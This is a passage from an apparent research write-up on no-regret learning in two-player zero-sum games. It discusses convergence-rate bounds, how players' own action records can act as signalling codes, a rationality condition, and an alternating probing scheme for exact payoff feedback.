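Theorem 5.1 excludes both codes because it assumes that not even the column player observes its own actions. Without a record of them, the column player sees only wins and losses that look like fair coin flips for every ε. The record contains information that the row player needs, although the column player can find its own optimal strategy without it.

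The log-barrier algorithm and Zhang's October algorithm both use the player's own actions in their updates, so the t^(-1/4) upper and lower bounds strictly speaking apply to different classes of algorithms. Under the more common definition, which lets each player use its own actions and payoffs, it is not known whether t^(-1/4) is the best possible rate.

It is hard to find a condition that rules out signalling but still allows learning. A column player who moves towards the more profitable column is learning in the ordinary way, but the move also alerts the row player to the row player's own mistake. The storage limit that Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim proposed in 2011 would not exclude the summary code, because the code requires only running totals for each column.

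Another option is to require good play against opponents who don't know the code. Zhang proves a property of this kind, called rationality. If the opponent's strategy converges, a player using the October algorithm eventually does as well as a best response to it, whatever rule the opponent follows. But players could use a code and still be rational if they switched to an ordinary algorithm when the opponent did not respond as expected.

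### Exact payoffs of mixed strategies

For players who observe the exact expected payoff of their two strategies, Maiti and colleagues list the tight lower bound as an open question.

The best rate is probably much faster than the t^(-1/4) of their algorithm if the players can take turns. Suppose the row player's strategy set has dimension n and the column player's has dimension m. The column player holds its strategy fixed for n + 1 rounds. The row player plays its current strategy once, then mixes in n test points, one per round, each with a tiny weight. Since there is no noise, the changes in payoff determine the expected payoff of every strategy in the row player's set. The players then swap roles for m + 1 rounds.

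After n + m + 2 rounds, both players have the information that exact gradient feedback would have given them in one round. They can use it to take one step of A2L, whose gap falls like 1/t with exact feedback. Taking turns slows convergence by a factor of n + m + 2, but the gap still falls like 1/t.

Unlike the algorithm of Maiti and colleagues, the scheme requires each player to know the dimension of the other's set. It also needs very precise measurements. With a test weight of 0.001, an error of one millionth in the observed payoff becomes an error of one thousandth in the estimate.
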